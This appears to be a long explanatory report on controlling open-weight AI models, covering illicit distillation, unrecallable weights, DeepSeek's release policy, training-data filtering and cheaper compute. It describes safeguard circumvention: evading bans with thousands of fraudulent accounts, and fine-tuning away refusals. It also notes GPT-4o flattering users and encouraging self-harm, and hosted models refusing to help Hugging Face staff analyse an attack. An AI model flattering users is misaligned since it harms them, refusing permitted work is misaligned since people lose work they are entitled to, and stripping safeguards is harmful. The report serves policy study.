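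Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, so any single account might look normal. Anthropic said the telltale pattern was near-identical requests, repeated tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

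This account comes from a competitor that used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. OpenAI gave the account some support when it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. But Fortune (2026) questioned how such conduct differs from standard industry practice, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, so the dispute is mainly about permission.

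Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its post doesn't measure how much the exchanges helped. Moonshot released K3 five months later, and Anthropic's account doesn't show how much of K3's ability, if any, came from Claude.

Unlike a copied file, a distilled model is a new set of weights, often with a different size and design, and its maker has to pay for the original model's outputs and for a training run. Distillation therefore replaces F in the formula with a smaller F, whereas copying the original file avoids F. Anyone who has the distilled weights can then copy them as cheaply as any others.

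The distilled model is also only a partial imitation, because it learns from the answers its maker collected. It may be good at coding, for example, but much weaker than the original at subjects its maker didn't ask about. A stolen file has all of the original's abilities, including any that the developer never offered to customers.

Stolen and distilled models also differ in their safeguards. A stolen model still refuses dangerous requests if the developer trained it to, unless someone trains that out, but the provider can no longer monitor its use. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep any of the original's safeguards. Their makers could add new ones, but the original developer has no say in that.

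Finally, distillation is harder to prove than theft of the weights. A developer that finds a stolen file can compare the weights in it with its own. A distilled model has different weights, so the developer has to rely on account records and similarities between the two models' outputs. Gomes lists watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's outputs, as a possible way to make distillation easier to recognise.

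## What can be done after weights are released

A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in a product after selling it can recall the product. In November 2016 the camera maker GoPro recalled the roughly 2,500 Karma drones it had sold, because some had lost power in flight, and offered the owners refunds. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in published weights would have to recall a file that thousands of strangers may have copied.

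### What a recall depends on

To recall a product, its maker first has to find it. Shops and makers keep sales records, and serial numbers identify the faulty units. A recall is also easier if owners still need the maker. For example, a drone's owner will eventually want new batteries and propellers, and the maker can insist on fixing the fault before supplying them.

Many devices also run firmware, built-in software that the maker can update over the internet. In August 2017, after reports that some of its Spark drones had fallen out of the air, DJI told owners that any Spark without the latest firmware would be unable to take off after 1 September. Drones not affected by any of these measures still stop working eventually, because their batteries and motors wear out.

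| What helps a recall | Drone | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known seller | Shop or maker may have a record of the buyer | Hosting site may have a record of the first download, but not of later copies |
| Traceable units | Each has a serial number | All copies are identical |
| Spare parts | Owner needs batteries and propellers | A file needs none |
| Firmware updates | Maker can require an update before flight | Users can ignore a new version |
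| Wear | Parts fail within a few years | A copy stays as good as the original |

The computers that run a model do wear out, but the same file will run on their replacements.

Drones already sold are hard to retrieve too. An owner can keep a drone offline and skip the update, and hobbyists have altered DJI's firmware to remove its flight limits. Recalls rely on owners' cooperation. The Karma's owners had good reason to return a faulty drone for a refund, but somebody who bought a drone to drop grenades would ignore the request.

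Users of AI models would divide in the same way. If an open-weight model gives bad medical advice, the developer can publish a corrected version, and most users will switch because they want good advice. But someone who values the model for a dangerous ability will keep the old file. Being unable to recall weights therefore matters most for deliberate misuse, which is also what drone recalls are least effective against.

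Even so, each drone that stays in the wrong hands remains one machine. If a maker gets back 900 of 1,000 drones, the other 100 may still do harm, but there will never be more than 100 of them, and every crash reduces the number. Now suppose 1,000 people download a model and 900 delete it when the developer asks. If the model is popular enough that everyone who has a copy gives one to a new person each month, more than 1,000 people will have it again within four months.

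Synthetic DNA falls between the two. Cells can copy a purchased sequence, so a supplier that realises it has filled a dangerous order can't count on getting all of the DNA back. But the supplier usually knows who placed the order, and every sample is a physical object that someone has to store.

### What happened to models that developers tried to withdraw

After somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice against a popular program for downloading them. The weights kept circulating through BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

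In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, but soon withdrew it, saying they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights reposted them on Hugging Face, one of the sites from which the researchers had removed them.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a much more serious fault. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely.

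Some developers give up the option of withdrawing a model when they release it. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent in December 2023. NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, cited this release in its 2024 report on open weights as an example of why developers cannot take back access. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, but people who have the file can share it by other means, and BitTorrent's designers intended no single party to control it.

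These cases show that withdrawal can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. All four models attracted a lot of attention, so many people had copies and wanted to share them. An obscure model might well disappear once its developer deleted it, and hardly anyone would notice. GitHub said in its comments to NTIA that most of what people post online stays obscure, and that it becomes widely available only if platforms help others find it. But a model with an unusually useful dangerous ability is unlikely to stay obscure.

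### Safeguards in released weights

A developer that can't take a model back might hope that the model's safeguards will hold wherever the file goes. Providers of hosted models usually screen requests and answers with separate programs and train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests.

The screening programs are separate from the weights. A developer can publish them alongside the model, but users can leave them switched off. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them. According to the paper, users can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so the realistic aim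 is to make this expensive and tedious.

The most durable protection Casper and colleagues describe is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Filtering the training data leaves less for a later user to uncover. Removing a model's refusals only unlocks knowledge it already has, so a user would have to supply whatever is missing.

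Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about biological weapons by filtering out the relevant science. But filtering did not work in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and it seems to do little to prevent rudeness or make a model refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for general behaviour or very narrow topics. Their paper is a survey, and O'Brien led one of the successful filtering studies it cites, so independent replications would be stronger evidence than its overall conclusion.

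Filtering also has drawbacks. The method in O'Brien's study used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start over. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove a dangerous ability, such as attacking computer networks, without removing a closely related useful one, such as defending them.

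A developer that wants durable safeguards therefore has to plan for them months before it decides whether to publish the weights because, unlike a website filter, they can't be added in the last week.

### Measures that remain after release

A model can't be recalled once its weights are released, but some measures still make it harder to get or run, and others limit the damage it can do.

The simplest option is to remove the weights from hosting sites. This won't stop anyone who already has the file or knows where to find it elsewhere, but it does stop casual users from coming across it. It should work better for the largest models, because many people can keep an 11-gigabyte file and share it from home, but few will do so with Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes.

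Governments could also put duties on the companies that run open models for customers. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective. Most people who want to use K3, for example, will go to Moonshot or another company that hosts it, and a government could order the companies in its own country to stop hosting it or to screen requests. Such an order wouldn't reach foreign hosts or an organisation with its own servers, and it would have almost no effect on a model that runs on a laptop.

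Licences are a weaker form of control. Some forbid harmful uses, but NTIA warns that these licences can be hard to enforce. A hosting company with a name, assets and customers has far more reason to obey a licence than an anonymous criminal does.

A developer can also warn the people who build products on its model. DeepSeek has advised businesses that use open models in their services to add risk controls comparable to its own, according to tech360.tv. This advice helps companies that want to protect their customers but didn't realise the download doesn't include the online filters.

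The last measure is to strengthen whatever the model could be used to attack. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that before the Chinese developer Z.AI published its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems. This measure works without finding the copies, because a repaired flaw stays repaired no matter how many people download the model. But defenders have to act in time, and protecting people from a disease or a convincing lie is much harder than fixing a known software flaw.

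### How hosted models differ

With a hosted model, the provider has the only authorised copy and can change it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show how much this matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have reverted every copy of gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

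Hosted access also lets a provider block particular customers without cutting off the others. But blocked customers may return under new accounts, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop the distillation of Claude.

According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek could close the hackers' accounts and search its records for other victims if they used its own service, but not if they ran downloaded weights.

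Suspending a hosted model still has limits. It doesn't delete harmful code or fraudulent messages the model has already written, or affect stolen copies or models distilled from it. Harmless customers may also lose a service that their own products rely on. For them, suspension is harsher than most drone recalls, since GoPro's customers got their money back.

A developer has the most control over a model before anyone outside the company can use it. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) mentions both as background to a new policy that applies the same caution to open weights.

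### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, which became well known by publishing models such as R1, published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to release the weights of future models. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, the company compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it to one of three levels. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the levels as follows.

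| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

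The safety margin is the gap between the risk left after all precautions and a "red line", the most risk DeepSeek will accept. If a model fails, the company can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

Because released weights can't be recalled, DeepSeek assesses downloads separately from its website and its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for online use doesn't authorise publication of the weights, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model without offering it for download.

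TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has to turn off its online service's safeguards when it tests any model it may publish. This is a sensible minimum, because users will run the model without them. But leaving out a filter is the easiest change a user can make, and Casper and colleagues argue that developers also need to test what a model can do after someone has deliberately tampered with it.

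The levels are weaker because they are relative to the best open model. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model, slightly better at finding software flaws than any open model. If a rival then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is exactly as capable as before. The standard for comparison can only rise, because nobody can recall the rival's weights.

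A reasonable argument for this approach is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little. NTIA likewise recommends judging a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. But the agency warns that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to publish a second. Several developers could each release a model slightly more dangerous than those already available, and the total risk could grow a lot without any single release looking risky by comparison. The normal safety assessment at L1 should guard against this, if its limits are absolute and DeepSeek applies them strictly.

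Outsiders may find that hard to judge. DeepSeek keeps the written evidence for an L3 release internally, and its ethics committee of at least seven people consists mainly of its own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. The red lines also involve a good deal of judgement. According to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, the company acknowledges that experts in several of these fields disagree about where the limits should be. Yicai journalist Liu Xiaojie writes that it remains to be seen whether developers will keep their voluntary promises, especially when safety conflicts with profit.

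The policy is still more open than DeepSeek's earlier practice. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had to rely on an unnamed source to report that the company tested for such dangers at all. DeepSeek has since promised a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of its V4-Pro model, which the safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026.

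DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model under the policy, but Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Qwen is among the world's most downloaded families of open models. Ding and Anderson connect the decision with growing concern in China about models that can carry out cyberattacks, but they give no explanation from Alibaba. The company may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who can't download a model have to pay to use it online.

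Alibaba still publishes some weights. In early December, TechNode reported that the company had released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. The name indicates 35 billion parameters, which would need about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a single gaming card could run it. By publishing a weaker model and keeping the strongest on its own servers, Alibaba retains control of the one whose mistakes would probably do the most harm.

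### The case against withholding weights

Withholding weights makes it harder for outsiders to examine a model. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers of open weights seriously, note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. With only a hosted version, researchers see what the provider allows, and the provider can change the model during a study.

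NTIA points out that most research on what models can do uses models that developers have already released. Researchers may therefore find proof that a model is too dangerous to release only when it is too late to prevent the release. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the weights to selected researchers first. But they may not select the most critical researchers, and the weights may leak, as LLaMA's did after a limited release of this kind.

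Users also lose some control when they have to rely on a hosted model. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. Inc. Russia notes that business customers could become more dependent on DeepSeek's online service if it stops publishing its best models, though they could still turn to open models from other developers. A provider can also suspend a hosted model for commercial or political reasons as easily as for safety. Hugging Face's staff had a milder version of this problem when hosted models refused to help them analyse the July 2026 attack.

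DeepSeek itself accepts much of this case. It says it remains committed to open weights because they help research, make models more transparent and strengthen society's defences. So the disagreement is mostly about which models to publish and how long to wait.

On timing, the two possible mistakes are unequal. A developer that withholds a safe model can publish it next month, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. Let b be the benefit that the public loses if the developer waits another month, H the harm that publishing a dangerous model would add, and q the chance that another month of testing would reveal such a danger in time. Waiting is worthwhile if

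q × H > b

If a month's delay costs the public $10 million and a dangerous release would add $5 billion of harm, the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding the danger is above 0.2%. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate H or q with much confidence.

The formula doesn't justify waiting forever. Each month of testing that finds nothing makes the next month less likely to find something, so q falls. H is also small if other developers have already published equally dangerous models, because it counts only the harm that this release would add.

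One compromise is a staged release, in which a developer offers the model online first and publishes the weights later if no serious problem appears. DeepSeek's policy calls for the company to consider this for L2 models. But the online stage has to be long enough for people to find the problems. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after first offering the model online.

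## Why one model's many uses make it hard to control the dangerous ones

DeepSeek's policy judges a model by what it could do in four areas of risk, but most people who download a model want it for other things, such as writing software or summarising documents. The same file holds the abilities they want and the ones DeepSeek worries about, so a developer can't publish only the useful ones unless it finds a way to separate them.

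### How general each technology is

Economists call a technology with uses across the whole economy a general-purpose technology. An influential definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the Journal of Econometrics published in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it, such a technology should spread to most sectors, keep improving so that its users' costs fall, and help people invent other things. Steam engines, electricity and computers are common examples.

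*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early study of language models and jobs, argued that these models met all three conditions, though it did not systematically measure how many businesses used them. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, disagreed, arguing that the models were not a single recognisable technology, that most economic activities made little use of them, and that they depended on chips and specialists that few organisations had. The objection about use is now out of date. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says AI is used in nearly every sector, although it does not measure this. But "AI" still covers very different systems, some far narrower than a chatbot.

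Drones and DNA synthesizers only partly meet the definition. Both have improved, and both have led to other inventions, such as software that turns aerial photographs into maps. But a drone is useful only where somebody needs to see, carry or hit something from the air. A synthesizer has many uses within biology, because its DNA could go into a vaccine, a crop or a microbe that makes a drug, but it makes only DNA.

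| | Drone | DNA synthesizer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Flight for a camera or load | DNA in a chosen order | Text and computer code |
| Where people use it | Filming, inspection, farming, delivery, war | Medicine, farming, industry and research that involve biology | Most work that involves language or code |
| What a user changes to cause harm | The load or the target | The sequence | The request, or what they do with the answer |

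The difference is therefore one of degree, and it can be roughly measured by how much a tool's uses have in common. Every use of a drone involves a flight and every use of a synthesizer involves a sequence, so a law can set rules for flights or sequences. When a model helps one person with a contract and another with a computer virus, the two uses have little in common beyond a typed request.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies to explain economic growth, so a technology can meet their definition without being hard to control. AI is hard to control because one product has both harmful and harmless abilities.

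### No separate product to license

A government can license a dangerous product if it can tell that product apart from harmless ones. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find that nuclear technology allows this distinction. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The United States therefore pursues energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which its partners receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero see no equivalent distinction in AI, because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

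Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for its power stations, and the same process can supply plutonium for a bomb. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can also go on to enrich it for a bomb. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. The closest equivalent for AI is a model's score on a hacking test, but that score probably rises as the model gets better at ordinary programming, so limiting hacking ability could also limit programming ability.

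China's Ministry of Commerce faced this problem in the export controls it proposed in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that discover vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). The ban can name a program that only writes malware because it is a separate product, but a general model's ability to write malware is part of the same product as its other uses. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models deemed "world-leading", which would affect foreign translators and accountants as well as hackers.

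A provider that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses it. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. This lets them use a dangerous ability for good purposes without making it available to everyone.

### What a test before release can miss

People have also been late to discover harmful uses of earlier technology. Consumer drone makers, for example, did not design their products to drop grenades. But a drone's motors and battery limit how much it can lift, and the maker knows that limit before selling the drone. A model's developer has no such specification of what the model can do, because it trains the model on an enormous amount of text and does not choose every ability the model acquires.

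Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. They leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from documents that a filter had approved. No existing theory can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training data.

Developers don't always know what is in the data, either. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, Moonshot found hacking material and vulnerability-research tasks mixed into its training data. Moonshot caught this before release, but a company that wasn't looking might have learned of it only from the finished model's behaviour.

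Testing the finished model helps, but a test covers only what the testers look for. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British and American government AI testing institutes, assessed Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. The preliminary assessment covered only cyberattacks. It found K3 well below the newest frontier models, but the British institute still warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. A low score may also understate what a model can do, because someone with a better method may get more out of it than the testers did.

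Users can also add to what a released model can do. Someone who has the weights can connect the model to tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, or fine-tune it on new material. As with other general-purpose technologies, some of the things people invent with it will be harmful. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned open-weight models for malicious tasks, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

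Drone owners modify their machines too, for example by adding a device that drops a load in flight. But a fine-tuned model is as easy to copy as the original, so the least skilled users benefit from whatever the most skilled ones add. A test before release measures only what the model can do before users modify it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge of biology

The main reply to these worries is that a developer can remove one dangerous ability before release and keep the rest. Some of the best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

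The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage passed this search. A small model trained to sort text could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the team skipped this check and discarded every flagged document. A milder version used the check in the last part of training, where it restored nearly half of the flagged documents.

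The team tested what the models still knew with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The standard questions were a poor measure, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the models judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

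The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid that protection, but it did not restore the dangerous biology knowledge in the filtered models.

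The filtered models still performed well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The model may add little then, since a person who can find the passage can also read it.

Fine-tuning the models took only about 17 hours on two accelerators, so an attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to prepare. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much such material an attacker would need.

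The models were also small, had not been trained as chatbots and were tested only with multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from fewer examples, so developers might have to filter their data more thoroughly. The experiment shows that a developer can keep a body of knowledge out of a small model without obvious damage to the rest of its knowledge, but it doesn't show that the same filter would work on a model the size of K3.

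Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. Doctors, for example, use viral vectors, one of the categories in the test, to carry genes into patients' cells. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted provider could keep such knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted customers. The filtered model's ability to use supplied information would then be an advantage.

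### Removing the ability to attack software

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of the training documents. Finding flaws in software depends less on such facts than on understanding what a program does and noticing where it could go wrong. Programmers need the same skill to write reliable code.

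Suppose a program doesn't check the length of a name that a user types in. An attacker and a defender both have to notice the missing check. The defender then adds it, while the attacker writes a name that exploits the flaw. Even then their work overlaps, because the defender may write the same kind of name to prove that the flaw is real and later to confirm that the repair worked.

Two Chinese developers have recently tried to separate attack from defence. Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited security training to defensive uses, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. A shorter Reuters version of the story adds that the company filtered out reverse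 engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates without seeing its original code.

Defenders use some of the skills that Tencent left out. They reverse-engineer malware to learn what it does, and companies pay specialists to break into their systems before criminals do. A model trained without these skills might have been less useful to Hugging Face's staff when they analysed the July attack. Hy4 can still find flaws, so an attacker could use it to find one and then use another model to write the attack.

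Tencent said its own specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. It plans to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Until then, outsiders have little evidence of how well the filtering worked.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It kept general programming material. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, The Indian Express reports. Nobody has independently verified the results.

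The filtered model failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%), but it still succeeded on about four-fifths of the test and outperformed its predecessor. So filtering made the new model less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but no less dangerous than the one Moonshot had already released. The remaining ability could come from general programming skill or from hacking material that the filter missed. A better filter could remove the missed material, but not an ability that comes from programming skill.

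The published figures also combine finding a flaw with exploiting it, so part of the drop may be a loss for defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including older systems that get little attention. Those organisations need a model that is good at finding flaws.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is weak if the frontier includes hosted models that only selected customers can use, because a model could stay below that frontier and still be the best hacking tool anyone can download.

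People may also find it easier to restore a model's hacking skills than the biology knowledge in O'Brien's experiment. Security researchers publish many examples of flaws and attacks, and a computer can automatically check whether an attack on a test system worked, while checking a biological idea can take weeks in a laboratory. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive hacking material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". That seems fair for a measure meant only to make attacks harder.

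### Specialised biological models

Some AI models do only one kind of job. Biological models train mainly on protein or DNA sequences, and they may predict a protein's shape or propose a new sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes but can't draft a contract or write software, has about 93 million parameters, roughly 30,000 times fewer than Kimi K3. DeepMind trained it in a few weeks, and academic researchers have since trained their own version from scratch.

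Most of these models serve medicine and basic research, but some could help a person alter a virus or a toxin. Because they are a separate product, a government could license them and place the burden on biologists instead of on everyone who uses AI. However, a rule aimed at expensive training runs would miss many of them. An American executive order of October 2023 therefore set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ calculations in training for models in general, but at 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

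Identifying a program does not settle which of its uses to allow, because one that designs proteins could propose either a medicine or a poison. Filtering the training data can help here too. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many forms of life, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But someone who has the missing sequences could retrain a model on them, and a smaller model would take less computing power to retrain.

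A general model can also operate a specialised one, preparing its inputs and explaining the results to someone who is not a biologist. That person would still face the physical and practical obstacles to making a weapon. But testing either model alone would not show how much the two could help that person together.

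## Why the best models improve while older capabilities get cheaper

A developer can filter hacking or biology out of its own model, but it can't stop others from training a model with those abilities later, when training costs less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example of this fall in cost. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. Meanwhile, the companies with the largest budgets were training models that could do far more than classify photographs. Pilz and colleagues attribute both changes to increased compute efficiency.

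### How one improvement has two effects

In their model, a developer invests i dollars in computing power for training. Hardware converts the money into a number of calculations, b, and algorithms convert the calculations into a trained model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h describes how many calculations a dollar buys, and f_a describes how much performance the developer gets from them. Performance means a directly measurable result, such as accuracy on a test. Pilz and colleagues use "capability" for what a model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance tends to rise smoothly with computation, while a capability may appear suddenly.

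AI chips and algorithms both improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of calculations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, about every nine months. The same investment therefore buys more performance each year.

Suppose a $10 million training run produced a model that scored 60% on some test last year. This year a developer might get the same score for $2.5 million, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer could instead spend $10 million again and score 70%. This is the performance effect, and the richest developers benefit from it too.

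They illustrate the result with three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond it. If the capability is dangerous, the large investor is likely to encounter it first, but others will soon have it too.

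The example assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that all of them benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that they can use only models they have trained themselves.

### How long a smaller developer has to wait

The model also gives a rough waiting time. Suppose the leader spends B to reach a capability for the first time, and the cost of training a model with that capability then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is B/g^t. A developer whose budget is r times smaller can afford it when g^t = r, so the wait is

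t = ln r / ln g

The table gives the wait in years.

| Yearly fall in training cost | A tenth of the leader's budget | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Fourfold | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

A fourfold gain per year is a reasonable middle case. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses yearly gains of 2.8-fold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware, which multiply to about 3.9-fold.

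The same gains help the leader during those 3.3 years. By the time the smaller developer matches the leader's old model, the leader can train a new one on the same budget with 100 times as much effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms.

In practice, leaders' budgets have grown quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Higher spending by the leader lengthens the smaller developer's wait for later capabilities, though not for the first one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the leader's spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a capability the leader reaches a year from now will initially cost 3.6 times as much as one it reaches today, and the smaller developer will wait 4.2 years for it instead of 3.3. Each further year adds about eleven months to the wait.

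Small developers may also gain less from new algorithms. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances have helped mainly developers with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency 10 to 50 times or more at large scale but offered little benefit in small models. Three techniques that work at any scale gave his team a combined gain of only about 3.5-fold. The team tested these on a model with 165 million parameters and relied partly on published work to classify other advances, so the exact ratio of large-scale to small-scale gains is uncertain. Leading developers also publish fewer details of their methods than they used to. Threefold may therefore be more realistic than fourfold for a small developer.

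These waits apply only to people who train their own models. Someone who downloads published weights gets the capability without having to match the leader's spending. Suppose four companies reach a capability in January, March, June and September, and only the June company publishes its weights, in July. Anyone who can find the hardware to run the model can then have the capability six months after the leader did, whatever their training budget.

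In this example, the other three companies' caution doesn't affect the date. If the June company also held back, the date would depend on the next developer able to train such a model and willing to publish it. The least restrictive capable developer therefore decides when everyone gets access. DeepSeek's release policy and Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model can delay access only until another developer publishes an equally good model.

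### How fast the frontier is rising

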